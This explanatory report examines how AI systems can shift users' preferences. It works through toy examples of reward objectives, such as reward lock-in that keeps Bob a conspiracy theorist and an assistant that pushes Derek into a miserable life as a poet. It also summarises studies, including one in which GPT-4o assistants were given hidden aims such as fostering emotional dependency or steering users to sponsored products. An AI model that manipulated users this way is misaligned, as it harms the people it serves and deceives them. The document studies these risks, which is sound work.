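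## What goes wrong when earlier or undisturbed preferences have the last word?

The penalty and the path-specific objective both use preferences the AI did not shape as the standard for its behavior. So far the difficulty has been finding out what those preferences are, but even a developer who knew them exactly could build an AI that treats people badly by serving those preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show how this happens in small examples where they specify everything about the person, including how each action would change that person.

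### The case for the initial baseline

Under the initial baseline, the AI maximizes

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This formula uses $\theta_0$ where real-time reward uses $\theta_t$. An AI can affect a person's state of mind at step $t$, but not their state of mind before it acted. Persuading Alice to love fast food therefore doesn't raise the score of a fast-food order under this formula.

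The initial baseline also handles a case in which current satisfaction fails badly. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who, in his ordinary state, gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences him. In his influenced state, he gives 25 and 20. He prefers that the AI do nothing by 5 points in both states. An AI that follows his initial preferences would therefore do nothing, but one that maximizes the total of his ratings at each step would influence him at every step except the last, because he rates everything higher once influenced.

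Some people also ask for an initial baseline, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who get others to hold them to a plan because they expect their resolve to fail. Carroll and colleagues think an AI could do this too, since it can commit to a plan as long as the person can't switch it off. They also compare the objective to the philosopher Derek Parfit's "present-aim theory", the view that people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their later ones.

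These are good reasons to think that an AI gains nothing by changing the standard, but it may still gain by changing the person or keeping them from changing.

### Keeping Bob where he started

An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences never shows him conspiracy content if he starts out in his natural state. But suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. Each piece of conspiracy content then scores +100 and each step without any scores −100, even if Bob later changes his mind. Over ten steps, always showing him conspiracy content scores 1,000 and never showing it scores −1,000. The AI therefore keeps showing it to him, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

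Suppose Bob occasionally drifts back to his natural state by chance. He then wants the AI to stop and would rate the next piece of content at −100, but the score doesn't include that rating. The AI shows it to him anyway, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place, and apply it to a system that unnaturally keeps one person in a particular state of mind.

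The content Bob initially likes also keeps his preferences from changing, but in another example the AI has to get in the person's way. A player and a robot cook together in a video game. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but each onion she puts in a pot makes her enjoy handling onions more. While exploring a far corner of the kitchen, she finds some onions and decides to carry one back, since it would raise the team's score with almost no extra effort. If she does, she will want to spend more time on onions and less on deliveries, a worse outcome by her initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues conclude, by reasoning rather than by training such a robot, that a robot serving those preferences would block her way to the pot. This robot would resemble the agent that knocked the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it.

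They also give a case closer to current practice. A developer trains a reward model on what Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, likes to hear, then trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations to maximize that fixed reward. If Charlie approved of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he was bound to question them later. Developers commonly train AI systems by learning a reward model first and optimizing it afterwards, which on one interpretation amounts to using the initial baseline.

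### Derek the unhappy poet

The initial baseline can reward an AI for changing someone, which is more surprising than the lock-in one would expect from a standard that never changes. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it, but the baseline still rewards the assistant for motivating him because it judges the outcome by his original ambition.

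Ambitious Derek rates a life of poetry above his present one, so an AI that serves his initial preferences gets him to write poetry. He comes to hate it and rates each step at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him because ambitious Derek would still approve. By fulfilling Derek's initial ambition, the AI has changed him into someone who no longer shares it.

Suppose ambitious Derek rates each step as a poet +10 and every other step 0 (both numbers are made up). Over 100 steps of poetry, the AI scores 1,000, while Derek's own ratings total roughly −1,000. If he hated poetry a thousand times as much, his ratings would total about −1,000,000 and the AI would still score 1,000. The AI's score stays perfect however miserable he becomes, because unhappy Derek's ratings appear nowhere in its objective.

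Derek's change of heart is a side effect, but in another example the AI changes a preference as a means to an end. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, which scores 0 by his initial preferences, up from −1. The frightened man rates it at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that this example is rather implausible. A path-specific objective would remove the incentive here, because it would score the AI as if the man still aimed for two units and drank one. It would probably not protect Derek, since the AI doesn't need him to hate poetry to score well.

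One can reasonably defend the assistant for getting Derek started on poetry, because he knew that it wouldn't make him happy and he wanted it anyway. The assistant was helping him do what he cared about most. This defence is much weaker after 100 steps, when Derek knows from experience what a poet's life is like and the assistant still gives his opinion no weight.

### Why asking again may not help

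A developer could periodically record people's preferences again and retrain the AI on the new answers. This would help Derek because his unhappiness would count, but he would still have to become unhappy first. Carroll and colleagues work out what an AI would do if it made a new plan at every step, using the person's preferences at that moment. It would push Derek into poetry while he is ambitious, then leave him alone once he is unhappy.

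The same AI leaves natural Bob alone and keeps showing influenced Bob conspiracy content. Each time the developer asks influenced Bob what he wants, he says he wants more of it. Suppose he drifts back to his natural state on one step in a hundred and the AI converts him again on the next. If the developer retrains the AI at a random moment, there is about a 1% chance that Bob will be in his natural state. Otherwise, the developer collects more evidence that Bob wants conspiracy content.

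Retraining works when the AI's influence makes people dislike what it is doing, but fails when the influence makes them like it, which is the case baselines were meant to guard against. Frequent retraining also loses the main advantage of an initial baseline, because the newly recorded preferences include any effect the AI has already had on them.

### What the natural baseline repairs

The natural baseline lets the standard change, but only in the ways it would have changed without the AI:

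$$U_{NS} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This is the calculation that gave Alice's March order a score of −5.5, with $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ as the inaction policy. If her doctor would have cleared her in February anyway, and she would have relaxed about her diet, the assistant can order the burger in March without losing points.

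This also lets Bob return to his natural state if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would do so after one step, so only the first step is judged by the preferences he has as a conspiracy theorist. The AI does best by showing him one last piece of conspiracy content and then stopping.

However, the result depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the AI makes a new plan at every step, each time working out how Bob would develop from his current state. The best plan is again to show him one more piece of conspiracy content and then nothing. But that piece keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, so the next plan begins in the same way, and the AI never stops. Carroll and colleagues list this as the best policy for an AI that replans under the natural baseline. The default courses in the path-specific objective also restart from the person's current state, so a developer who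 uses them needs to watch for the same repetition.

Even with a fixed starting point, an AI gets no credit under the natural baseline for improving a user's preferences over what they would have become anyway. If Charlie would have gone on approving of his unhealthy thoughts for years, the therapy chatbot is judged by that approval. A tutor gets credit for better exam results if the pupil would have wanted them anyway, but none for getting the pupil to enjoy algebra.

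The natural baseline doesn't protect Derek either. Without the assistant he would never become a poet, so he would never learn to hate being one. His undisturbed preferences are the same as his initial ones, so the AI still pushes him into poetry.

Both baselines also fail on clickbait, for similar reasons. In the earlier made-up numbers, an ordinary article earns 5 points, a clickbait headline earns 8, and any item that follows clickbait earns 1. A reader who had never seen clickbait would not be disillusioned, so he would rate each clickbait headline at 8. Over ten items, both baselines therefore give constant clickbait 80 points and ordinary articles 50. The actual reader gives the clickbait 17 points, 8 for the first headline and 1 for each of the other nine. Both baselines miss the damage because it appears only in the disillusioned reader's ratings, which they don't count.

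### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare these two baselines with six other objectives. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the rating that someone in state $\theta$ gives step $t$, and the AI maximizes the expected value of each formula. Bob starts out natural unless otherwise noted, and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
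|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Converts him | Pushes him at every step except the last |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Leaves him alone if he starts natural, keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) R_\theta(t)$ | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
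| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that don't influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | Leaves him alone while he is natural, keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one | Pushes him |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen state $\theta^*$ | Leaves him alone if $\theta^*$ is natural Bob, converts him if it is influenced Bob | Pushes him if $\theta^*$ is ambitious Derek, leaves him alone if it is unhappy Derek |
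| ParetoUD | No single score: every reachable self must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think the AI should leave both men alone, but they stress that this is their own moral judgement and that readers may disagree. By their standard, real-time reward gives the right answer for Derek and the wrong one for Bob, while the natural baseline does the reverse. This is roughly what one would expect, since relying on current satisfaction protects people from changes that make them miserable, while relying on a baseline protects them from changes they would be glad of afterwards.

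Privileged reward can handle both cases correctly only if the developer uses Bob's preferences from before the AI influenced him and Derek's from afterwards. The developer therefore has to know which preferences should count in each case before choosing the objective.

The table leaves out mixtures. The penalty proposed in 2022 for recommenders amounted to adding up, with equal weight, the scores of the person's current, initial and undisturbed selves. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, each further piece of content gets 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 points, while leaving natural Bob alone earns 30, so the AI leaves him alone. Derek's poetry gets 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points a step, so the AI still pushes him, but it would stop if he hated being a poet by more than 20 points a step, which limits how miserable it can make him. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the mixture still keeps him one,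 because the scores of his current and initial selves outweigh that of his undisturbed self. The mixture also works only if points mean the same to every self. If influenced Bob gave each piece of content 300 points instead of 100, his score would outweigh the other two.

### Forbidding influence

The two objectives that leave both Bob and Derek alone are the ones Carroll and colleagues devised themselves. Constrained real-time reward lets the AI please the person as he is at each step, but only with policies that meet the condition

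$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Every path the person's state of mind could take must be exactly as likely as it would be if the AI did nothing. An AI that met this condition could still be useful in principle, for instance by paying Alice's electricity bill.

But almost anything interesting that an assistant does will change its user slightly. If it finds Alice a good recipe, she becomes a little more likely to enjoy cooking, and the condition forbids even a change that small. It also doesn't distinguish help from harm. Suppose Bob's friends would have a 20% chance of turning him into a conspiracy theorist. An AI that answers his questions about the moon landing honestly may reduce that to 10%, and the condition forbids this just as it forbids an increase to 30%. This strictness is why the condition so often permitted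 only inaction in the examples.

### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD allows influence as long as nobody objects, where "nobody" covers every state of mind that the AI could bring about in the person. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ has this property if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total rating by someone in state $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

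Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. Once in either career, Taylor would be glad to have it. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the rule allows the AI to persuade Taylor into either one. It doesn't settle which. A developer could break the tie arbitrarily, but that would be an odd way to choose someone's career. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work might use voting rules to break the tie.

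In a related debate about nudges, some philosophers and lawyers hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person thinks afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have produced that opinion, and proposed that the person should approve both before and after. ParetoUD extends this test to every self the AI could produce. Each self compares the policy only with inaction, by its own ratings, so ParetoUD, unlike mixtures, doesn't require anyone to decide whether a point means the same to natural Bob and influenced Bob.

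The drawback is that each reachable self has a veto. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy content, unhappy Derek vetoes poetry and tired Diana vetoes the nudge to work out. A self counts as reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of existing, even a policy the AI would never follow. Suppose Alice's assistant is about to book her a blood test, but by acting quite differently it could have turned her into someone who distrusts all doctors. That version of Alice could veto the blood test. A more persuasive AI can reach more selves, so the rule allows it to do less.

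In four of the five examples in Carroll and colleagues' table, the policy under ParetoUD is also to do nothing, or to go on showing ordinary news, which they treat as the default. The exception is the man who drinks too little water, and it isn't reassuring, since the rule allows the AI to frighten him. This is apparently because every version of him would rather he drank two units than one. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

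Inaction isn't neutral either, since it leaves Diana on the couch and Charlie with his unhealthy thoughts. Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its developers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. *Constructive Alignment* instead concludes from the same result that developers need some further way of judging how preferences change, because alignment becomes trivial if an AI has to satisfy every possible version of a person.

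### The same numbers with a different story

Such a judgement can't come from the payoffs alone, as the case of Diana showed. The initial and natural baselines keep the system from getting Diana to exercise, just as they keep it from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while real-time reward leads it to do both.

One could object that if the two cases really differ, the ratings must be incomplete, and a better method of learning people's preferences would capture the difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that developers will ever elicit everything relevant from the people concerned. A man who despises conspiracy theorists and a woman who is exhausted might well give the same answers on a ten-point scale.

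When a system has a single purpose, its developer can choose by hand which of its users' preferences to favor. A fitness app can favor the preferences its users have when they feel energized, perhaps with their consent. But a social media recommender affects its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and no single objective is likely to suit all of them.

### When society changes and the assistant doesn't

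Bob and Derek are each alone with an AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider a whole population whose circumstances keep changing. In their model, each user has values $V$, and society at any moment favours certain values $E$, which gradually move. Users learn from experience, which draws them towards $E$ at rate $w$. Each user also has an assistant with a stored picture $M$ of the user's values. The assistant draws the user towards this picture with strength $\alpha$ and updates the picture at rate $\lambda$:

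$$\dot V = \alpha (M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda (V - M)$$

The dots stand for rates of change. If society's values move at a steady speed $v$, users end up trailing behind by the distance

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right) v$$

In the default settings, $w$ is 0.05 and both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1. With these settings, users are 40 steps behind society, compared with 20 if their assistants had no effect on them. If the assistants updated their pictures ten times more slowly, users would be 220 steps behind. An initial baseline that is never updated corresponds to $\lambda = 0$. The equations imply that users then follow society at only a third of its speed, so they fall further behind for as long as the change continues.

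Users may not notice that they are falling behind. An assistant's picture of its user lags by an amount that depends on $v$ and $\lambda$ but not on the strength of the pull, $\alpha$, so a stronger pull doesn't make the assistant seem more out of date. In the model, people use their assistants less when the picture doesn't match them. With the default settings and steady change, the match is so good that people use their assistants 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because user and assistant agree while both fall behind.

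They also simulated sudden changes. The stronger the assistants' pull, the longer a population of 1,000 users took to recover. After one very large change, a weakly influenced population recovered quickly, while a strongly influenced one remained stuck and kept using its assistants. Recovery was much faster when the assistants updated their pictures quickly.

The lag may also slow society's adaptation, since people's values shape its institutions. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". By their formula, if institutions respond to people as fast as people learn from experience, society adapts at half the speed that outside pressures would otherwise produce, or a third with assistants at the default settings.

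The mathematics shows how large the lag would be, but the model assumes that lagging is bad, because it treats people as better off the closer their values are to those society currently favours. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that if society were abandoning protections for human rights, assistants that held people to their earlier values might do some good.

The model also makes rapid updating look safer than it is. Its assistants can only pull people back towards values they used to hold, so updating the record of those values more often mostly weakens the pull. A recommender that gains by shifting Bob towards new values would find a frequently updated baseline much easier to satisfy, because each update would include the change the recommender had just caused. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make a system swing back and forth. They also propose that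 assistants reduce their pull when users are out of step with society. To do that, an assistant must estimate which values now suit its user's circumstances, which is close to the judgement a baseline was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much can toy examples prove?

Carroll and colleagues call their examples "proofs of existence". In at least one example, each of the eight objectives either causes influence they find objectionable or is too cautious to be useful. This refutes the claim that any of these objectives is safe and useful everywhere. The examples don't help much in deciding whether to use an initial baseline in a music app, because that depends on how often such cases occur, which the examples weren't designed to measure.

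The simplicity of the examples partly strengthens the argument. The AI in them knows everyone's preferences and how each action would change them, and the objectives still fail, so better data wouldn't solve the problem. But the examples are also harsher than real life in some ways. Derek can't give up poetry or switch off his assistant, whereas a real person could do both, which would limit the damage. Even then, an AI that served the person's early ambition would score better if it talked them out of doing either.

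The failures also differ in how much they require. Derek's case requires a goal that makes people miserable once they reach it, and an AI that can push them there and hold them to it. Some people surely are miserable after getting what they wanted, but that isn't the usual result. Lock-in requires only a poor starting point and an AI that can maintain it. A platform that adopted an initial baseline today would record the preferences of people its recommender has served for years, and some of them may already be in influenced Bob's position. So lock-in is probably the more common danger, though nobody has measured how often either failure occurs.

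In many short interactions, people's preferences presumably hardly change. Initial, undisturbed and current preferences then give nearly the same ratings, so it matters little which the developer chooses. The choice becomes important when someone uses a system long enough, or trusts it enough, for their preferences to change.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic even about those cases. People regularly help friends whose wishes are changing, and mostly manage acceptably without a general theory. But a friend who had watched Bob become a conspiracy theorist would consider who persuaded him and whether they had lied, and none of the eight formulas includes either factor.

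## How much do people's preferences change with AI use, and compared with what?

The examples of Bob and Derek show what could go wrong, but not how much AI systems change people's preferences. Researchers can measure the change from the initial baseline by asking people what they want before and after they use a system. If they also ask similar people who didn't use it, those people's answers can stand in for the natural baseline, and the difference between the two groups' changes estimates the induced preference shift. Both calculations are harder than they sound, partly because people's answers vary even when nobody has tried to influence them.

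### How much answers vary without any AI

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured this variation in 404 people who took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they decided which patient in each of 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients in a random order so people wouldn't recognize them.

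When shown the same pair repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other. They changed their answers more often when the choice was hard, and people who weighed many features did so more than people who relied on a few.

These rates make a single before-and-after comparison unreliable. Suppose Alice gives her usual answer to a question 80% of the time and strays from it at random the rest of the time. If a developer asks her once in January and once in March, her two answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even though her views haven't changed. If she gives her usual answer 94% of the time, they will still differ 11% of the time. An initial baseline therefore needs several measurements of the same preference, preferably on different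 days.

Some of the change was systematic. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some people gradually relied more on the feature that mattered most to them, but their choices alone don't show why. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should probably follow their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case the survey helped form the preferences it was measuring, and the AI should probably follow the later answers.

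An old record of preferences also predicted some people's choices much less accurately than others'. The researchers trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were least stable on both of the study's measures than for the 147 most stable people. In three of four tests, its error rate for the least stable people also rose with the number of choices they had made since training.

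### The same people 22 months later

Two weeks is short compared with how long people use an AI system. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with people who had each written two to five sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave, as part of the PRISM study in November 2023. In September 2025, the researchers showed 530 of them their old statements and asked whether these still reflected their preferences, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed.

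Their use of AI had changed far more. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. Taken at face value, this suggests that people can start using AI heavily without changing their minds about how it should behave.

But agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing a new one. Seeing it reminds people of what they once thought, many of them will want to appear consistent, and a general wish for honest and concise answers is hard to disagree with. A stricter test would have asked participants to write a new statement before they saw the old one. When the researchers let participants edit their statements, 46.8% did so. That share and the share who said their statement still held add up to more than 100%, so at least 39% of participants must have said it still held and then changed it. The average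 edit was 121 characters, or about one sentence. The researchers call this small, but a one-sentence edit can change a preference substantially, for example by asking an AI to stop agreeing with everything.

When the researchers grouped the wishes by theme, only the wish for personalized guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people. These data can't establish whether using AI caused the increase, because by 2025 only about 11 of the 530 people had never used it. The apparent stability is equally hard to interpret. AI may not have influenced the people whose wishes stayed the same, or it may have kept them from changing their minds by continuing to serve their old wishes. Distinguishing ordinary stability from this kind of lock-in would require a comparison group without the system.

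*PRISM-X* also tested whether preferences recorded in 2023 were still useful. The researchers trained one version of a small language model on all the participants' pooled 2023 ratings, and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. In 2025, participants compared four models without knowing which was which. They chose the individually adapted version's first response 31.8% of the time, the pooled version's 28.5% and the original model's 22%. A version that received a written description of the user came last, at 17.7%, largely because its responses were shorter.

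Ratings that were almost two years old still helped, but mainly by showing what people in general liked. After longer conversations, participants rated the individually adapted model only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Their individual tastes may have changed since 2023, or the few dozen ratings each person gave may not have revealed much about those tastes. Both trained versions were also more sycophantic than the original, and participants rewarded sycophancy. A baseline built from old ratings can therefore preserve a person's liking for flattery along with their considered wishes.

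### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

To find out whether AI use causes a change, researchers have to assign people to different kinds of use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a trial run with OpenAI. They analyzed data from 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and also varied whether participants used text or one of two voices. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues.

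| Conversations | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Change in points | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% | 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% | 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% | 81.6% | −1.5 |

The share choosing AI rose 11.6 points from its initial level after a month of personal conversations. It fell 1.2 points in the non-personal group. If that group shows what would have happened anyway, the estimated effect of personal conversations is 11.6 + 1.2 = 12.8 points. The two baselines give similar estimates because the comparison group hardly changed. The estimates would have differed more if, say, news about chatbots had shifted everyone's preferences during the month.

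The groups started out 11.4 points apart. If they were about equal in size, random assignment would rarely produce such a gap by chance. A possible explanation is that people dropped out for different reasons. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 1,394 completed the four weeks, and the researchers excluded more people for reasons such as missed tasks and low usage. People who disliked discussing their feelings with a machine may have been more likely to leave the personal group, so those who stayed would have been keener on AI from the start. Comparing only the final shares would give an effect of 24.2 points, almost half of which was present on the first day.

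Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the initial gap, but only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Shi and colleagues also used a statistical model that adjusts for each person's first answer, and found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high after personal conversations as after non-personal ones. The adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how lonely someone was becoming.

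The trial also had no group without AI, so the 12.8 points measure the effect of personal conversations with ChatGPT compared with non-personal ones. If the share choosing it would have fallen by 4 points over the month without any AI, the effect of using ChatGPT for personal conversations would be 15.6 points. If friends and advertisements would have raised the share by 3 points anyway, the effect would be only 8.6. The initial answers weren't free of AI influence either, because nearly half the participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week.

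A control group can provide the kind of estimate used in the natural baseline. The earlier calculation for Alice assumed a 30% chance that she would have stopped caring about her diet without the assistant. A trial could estimate that chance for people like her, but couldn't show whether Alice herself would have been among the 30%. The average change also doesn't show how many people changed. The 11.6-point rise might mean that 11.6% of participants started choosing AI and nobody stopped, or that 25% started and 13.4% stopped. Because people's answers vary so much from week to week, some participants probably changed in each direction.

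People whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their first answers. This doesn't show that validation changed their preferences, because people who were starting to like ChatGPT more may have told it more about their problems, giving it more to validate. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would choose, not whom they actually confided in.

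### When the comparison group changes more

The same paper reports two shorter experiments that also included people who talked to a human. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, participants said whether they would prefer an AI or a human stranger next time. Shi and colleagues emphasize that 70.1% of those who talked to an AI chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human.

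The paper also gives the number of people with each initial choice in each group, from which one can calculate where the groups started:

| Conversation partner | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Here the choice of baseline makes a large difference. Talking to an AI increased the share choosing AI by 2.4 points from the initial baseline, but by 19.1 points relative to people who talked to a human stranger. Most of that gap is because people who talked to a stranger became much more willing to do so again. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, which may account for some of the change. Talking to a stranger also influences preferences, so this group doesn't show what would have happened without any conversation.

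Participants' ratings suggest a reason for the shift. On a seven-point scale, people found their human listener 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, and the AI 0.52 points less. On emotional support, the AI beat expectations by 1.07 points, while human listeners roughly met them. At least part of the shift may therefore be a change in people's beliefs about what each partner is like, rather than in their preferences.

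That comparison assumes that people learned something true. A warm conversation may lead someone to overestimate how much the next hundred will help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites two randomized trials of sustained AI use, one on relationships with AI and the other on personal advice. Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield of the UK AI Security Institute worked on both. According to the paper, neither trial found discernible long-term benefits for psychosocial health or well-being, although people readily followed the AI's advice, according to the advice study's title. These results concern well-being, so they don't show how far the participants' preferences changed, but they suggest that people's willingness to rely on an AI is weak evidence that relying on it is good for them.

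### An assistant with a hidden aim

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that, unlike those in these trials, had instructions to change people's minds. Each of the 1,035 participants chose an everyday question on a topic such as money, health or relationships, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with an assistant built on GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

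Some of the assistants had a hidden aim that was harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent or steering them towards sponsored products. Others had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging the user to seek support offline or pointing out cheaper options. The rest had no hidden aim. In each case, some assistants also received a profile of the user. The table gives the average change in points, with positive numbers meaning a change in the direction of the hidden aim:

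| Hidden aim | Without a user profile | With a user profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.70 | +10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| None | +3.45 | −0.50 |

The assistants with harmful aims shifted people by about 10 points, while the assistants without a hidden aim shifted them by an average of 1.44 points. User profiles made no significant difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prosocial assistants had little effect because many people already agreed with them. The result therefore doesn't show that harmful aims are inherently more persuasive. As in the ChatGPT trial, everyone in the comparison group used an AI, so the difference measures the effect of the hidden aim.

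The shifts were in beliefs, measured immediately after one conversation, and may have faded by the next day. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so many people moved in the opposite direction from their group's average.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how far each person would shift. Four models read the conversation and the person's first rating, then predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for about 15% to 21% of the variation. Adding demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently help. According to the paper's abstract, the models underestimated the shifts, but the detailed results are mixed. The average shift was 3.3 points. Without personal details, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.1 predicted 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash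 predicted 5.5, and Llama 3.1 70B predicted 6.1.

These predictions help little with any one person. The best model's root mean square error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for simply predicting that nobody would change (this measure gives large mistakes extra weight). All four models are old, and newer ones may do better. But these models had an easier task than estimating a natural baseline, because they could read the conversation that caused the shift. Estimating a natural baseline requires predicting what someone would have come to want without that conversation.

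### Distorted values in real conversations

Outside a trial, a company usually has only records of conversations. Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's assistant. They looked for three kinds of harm, in which users come to believe something false about the world, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values.

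Most of the study measures potential for harm. For value judgements, severe potential means a user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI, for instance by treating its verdicts as better than their own on everything from parenting to politics. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations met this standard. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

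Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. For values, the transcript had to show that the user adopted a moral stance from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The researchers treated the change as legitimate development if the user argued back, felt clearer afterwards, or found that the new view fitted their deeper commitments. The classifier's instructions contrast a user who says "I've decided" with one who says "you convinced me". The classifier had to answer "unknown" if the evidence was unclear.

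Sharma and colleagues found no cases of distorted values in the 1.5 million conversations. They found false beliefs that users had taken from the AI in 0.048% of them, and regretted actions in 0.018%. They acknowledge that the zero for values is weak evidence of how often distortion occurs, because they could detect it only if the user expressed regret within the same conversation. Someone who realizes a month later that an assistant talked them out of a friendship is unlikely to return to that conversation and say so.

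The test also can't detect influence that people are happy with. If an assistant turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and he says he has thought it over and now sees clearly, his new values look like legitimate development. His false beliefs could still count as distorted, because someone can check them against the facts whether or not he regrets them. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

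User feedback shows a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted values they later disowned (so the classifier evidently did find some distorted values in this set). People gave worse ratings when they had noticed the harm, as users in those two categories had by definition.

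The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose over the period, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why without a comparison group. The models changed, as did the people who used them and chose to leave ratings, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

### How the question shapes the baseline

People's recorded preferences also depend on what researchers ask. In short experiments by Shi and colleagues, between 63% and 70% of participants initially chose AI to discuss an emotional experience. In the month-long trial, only 25.4% initially chose it for personal issues. They suggest this is partly because the human option in the short experiments was a stranger, while people in the trial could think of a friend or therapist. The trial also let participants choose both. A developer who took the initial baseline from the short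 experiments would conclude that most people wanted to confide in an AI before they had used it much, while one who took it from the trial would conclude that most did not.

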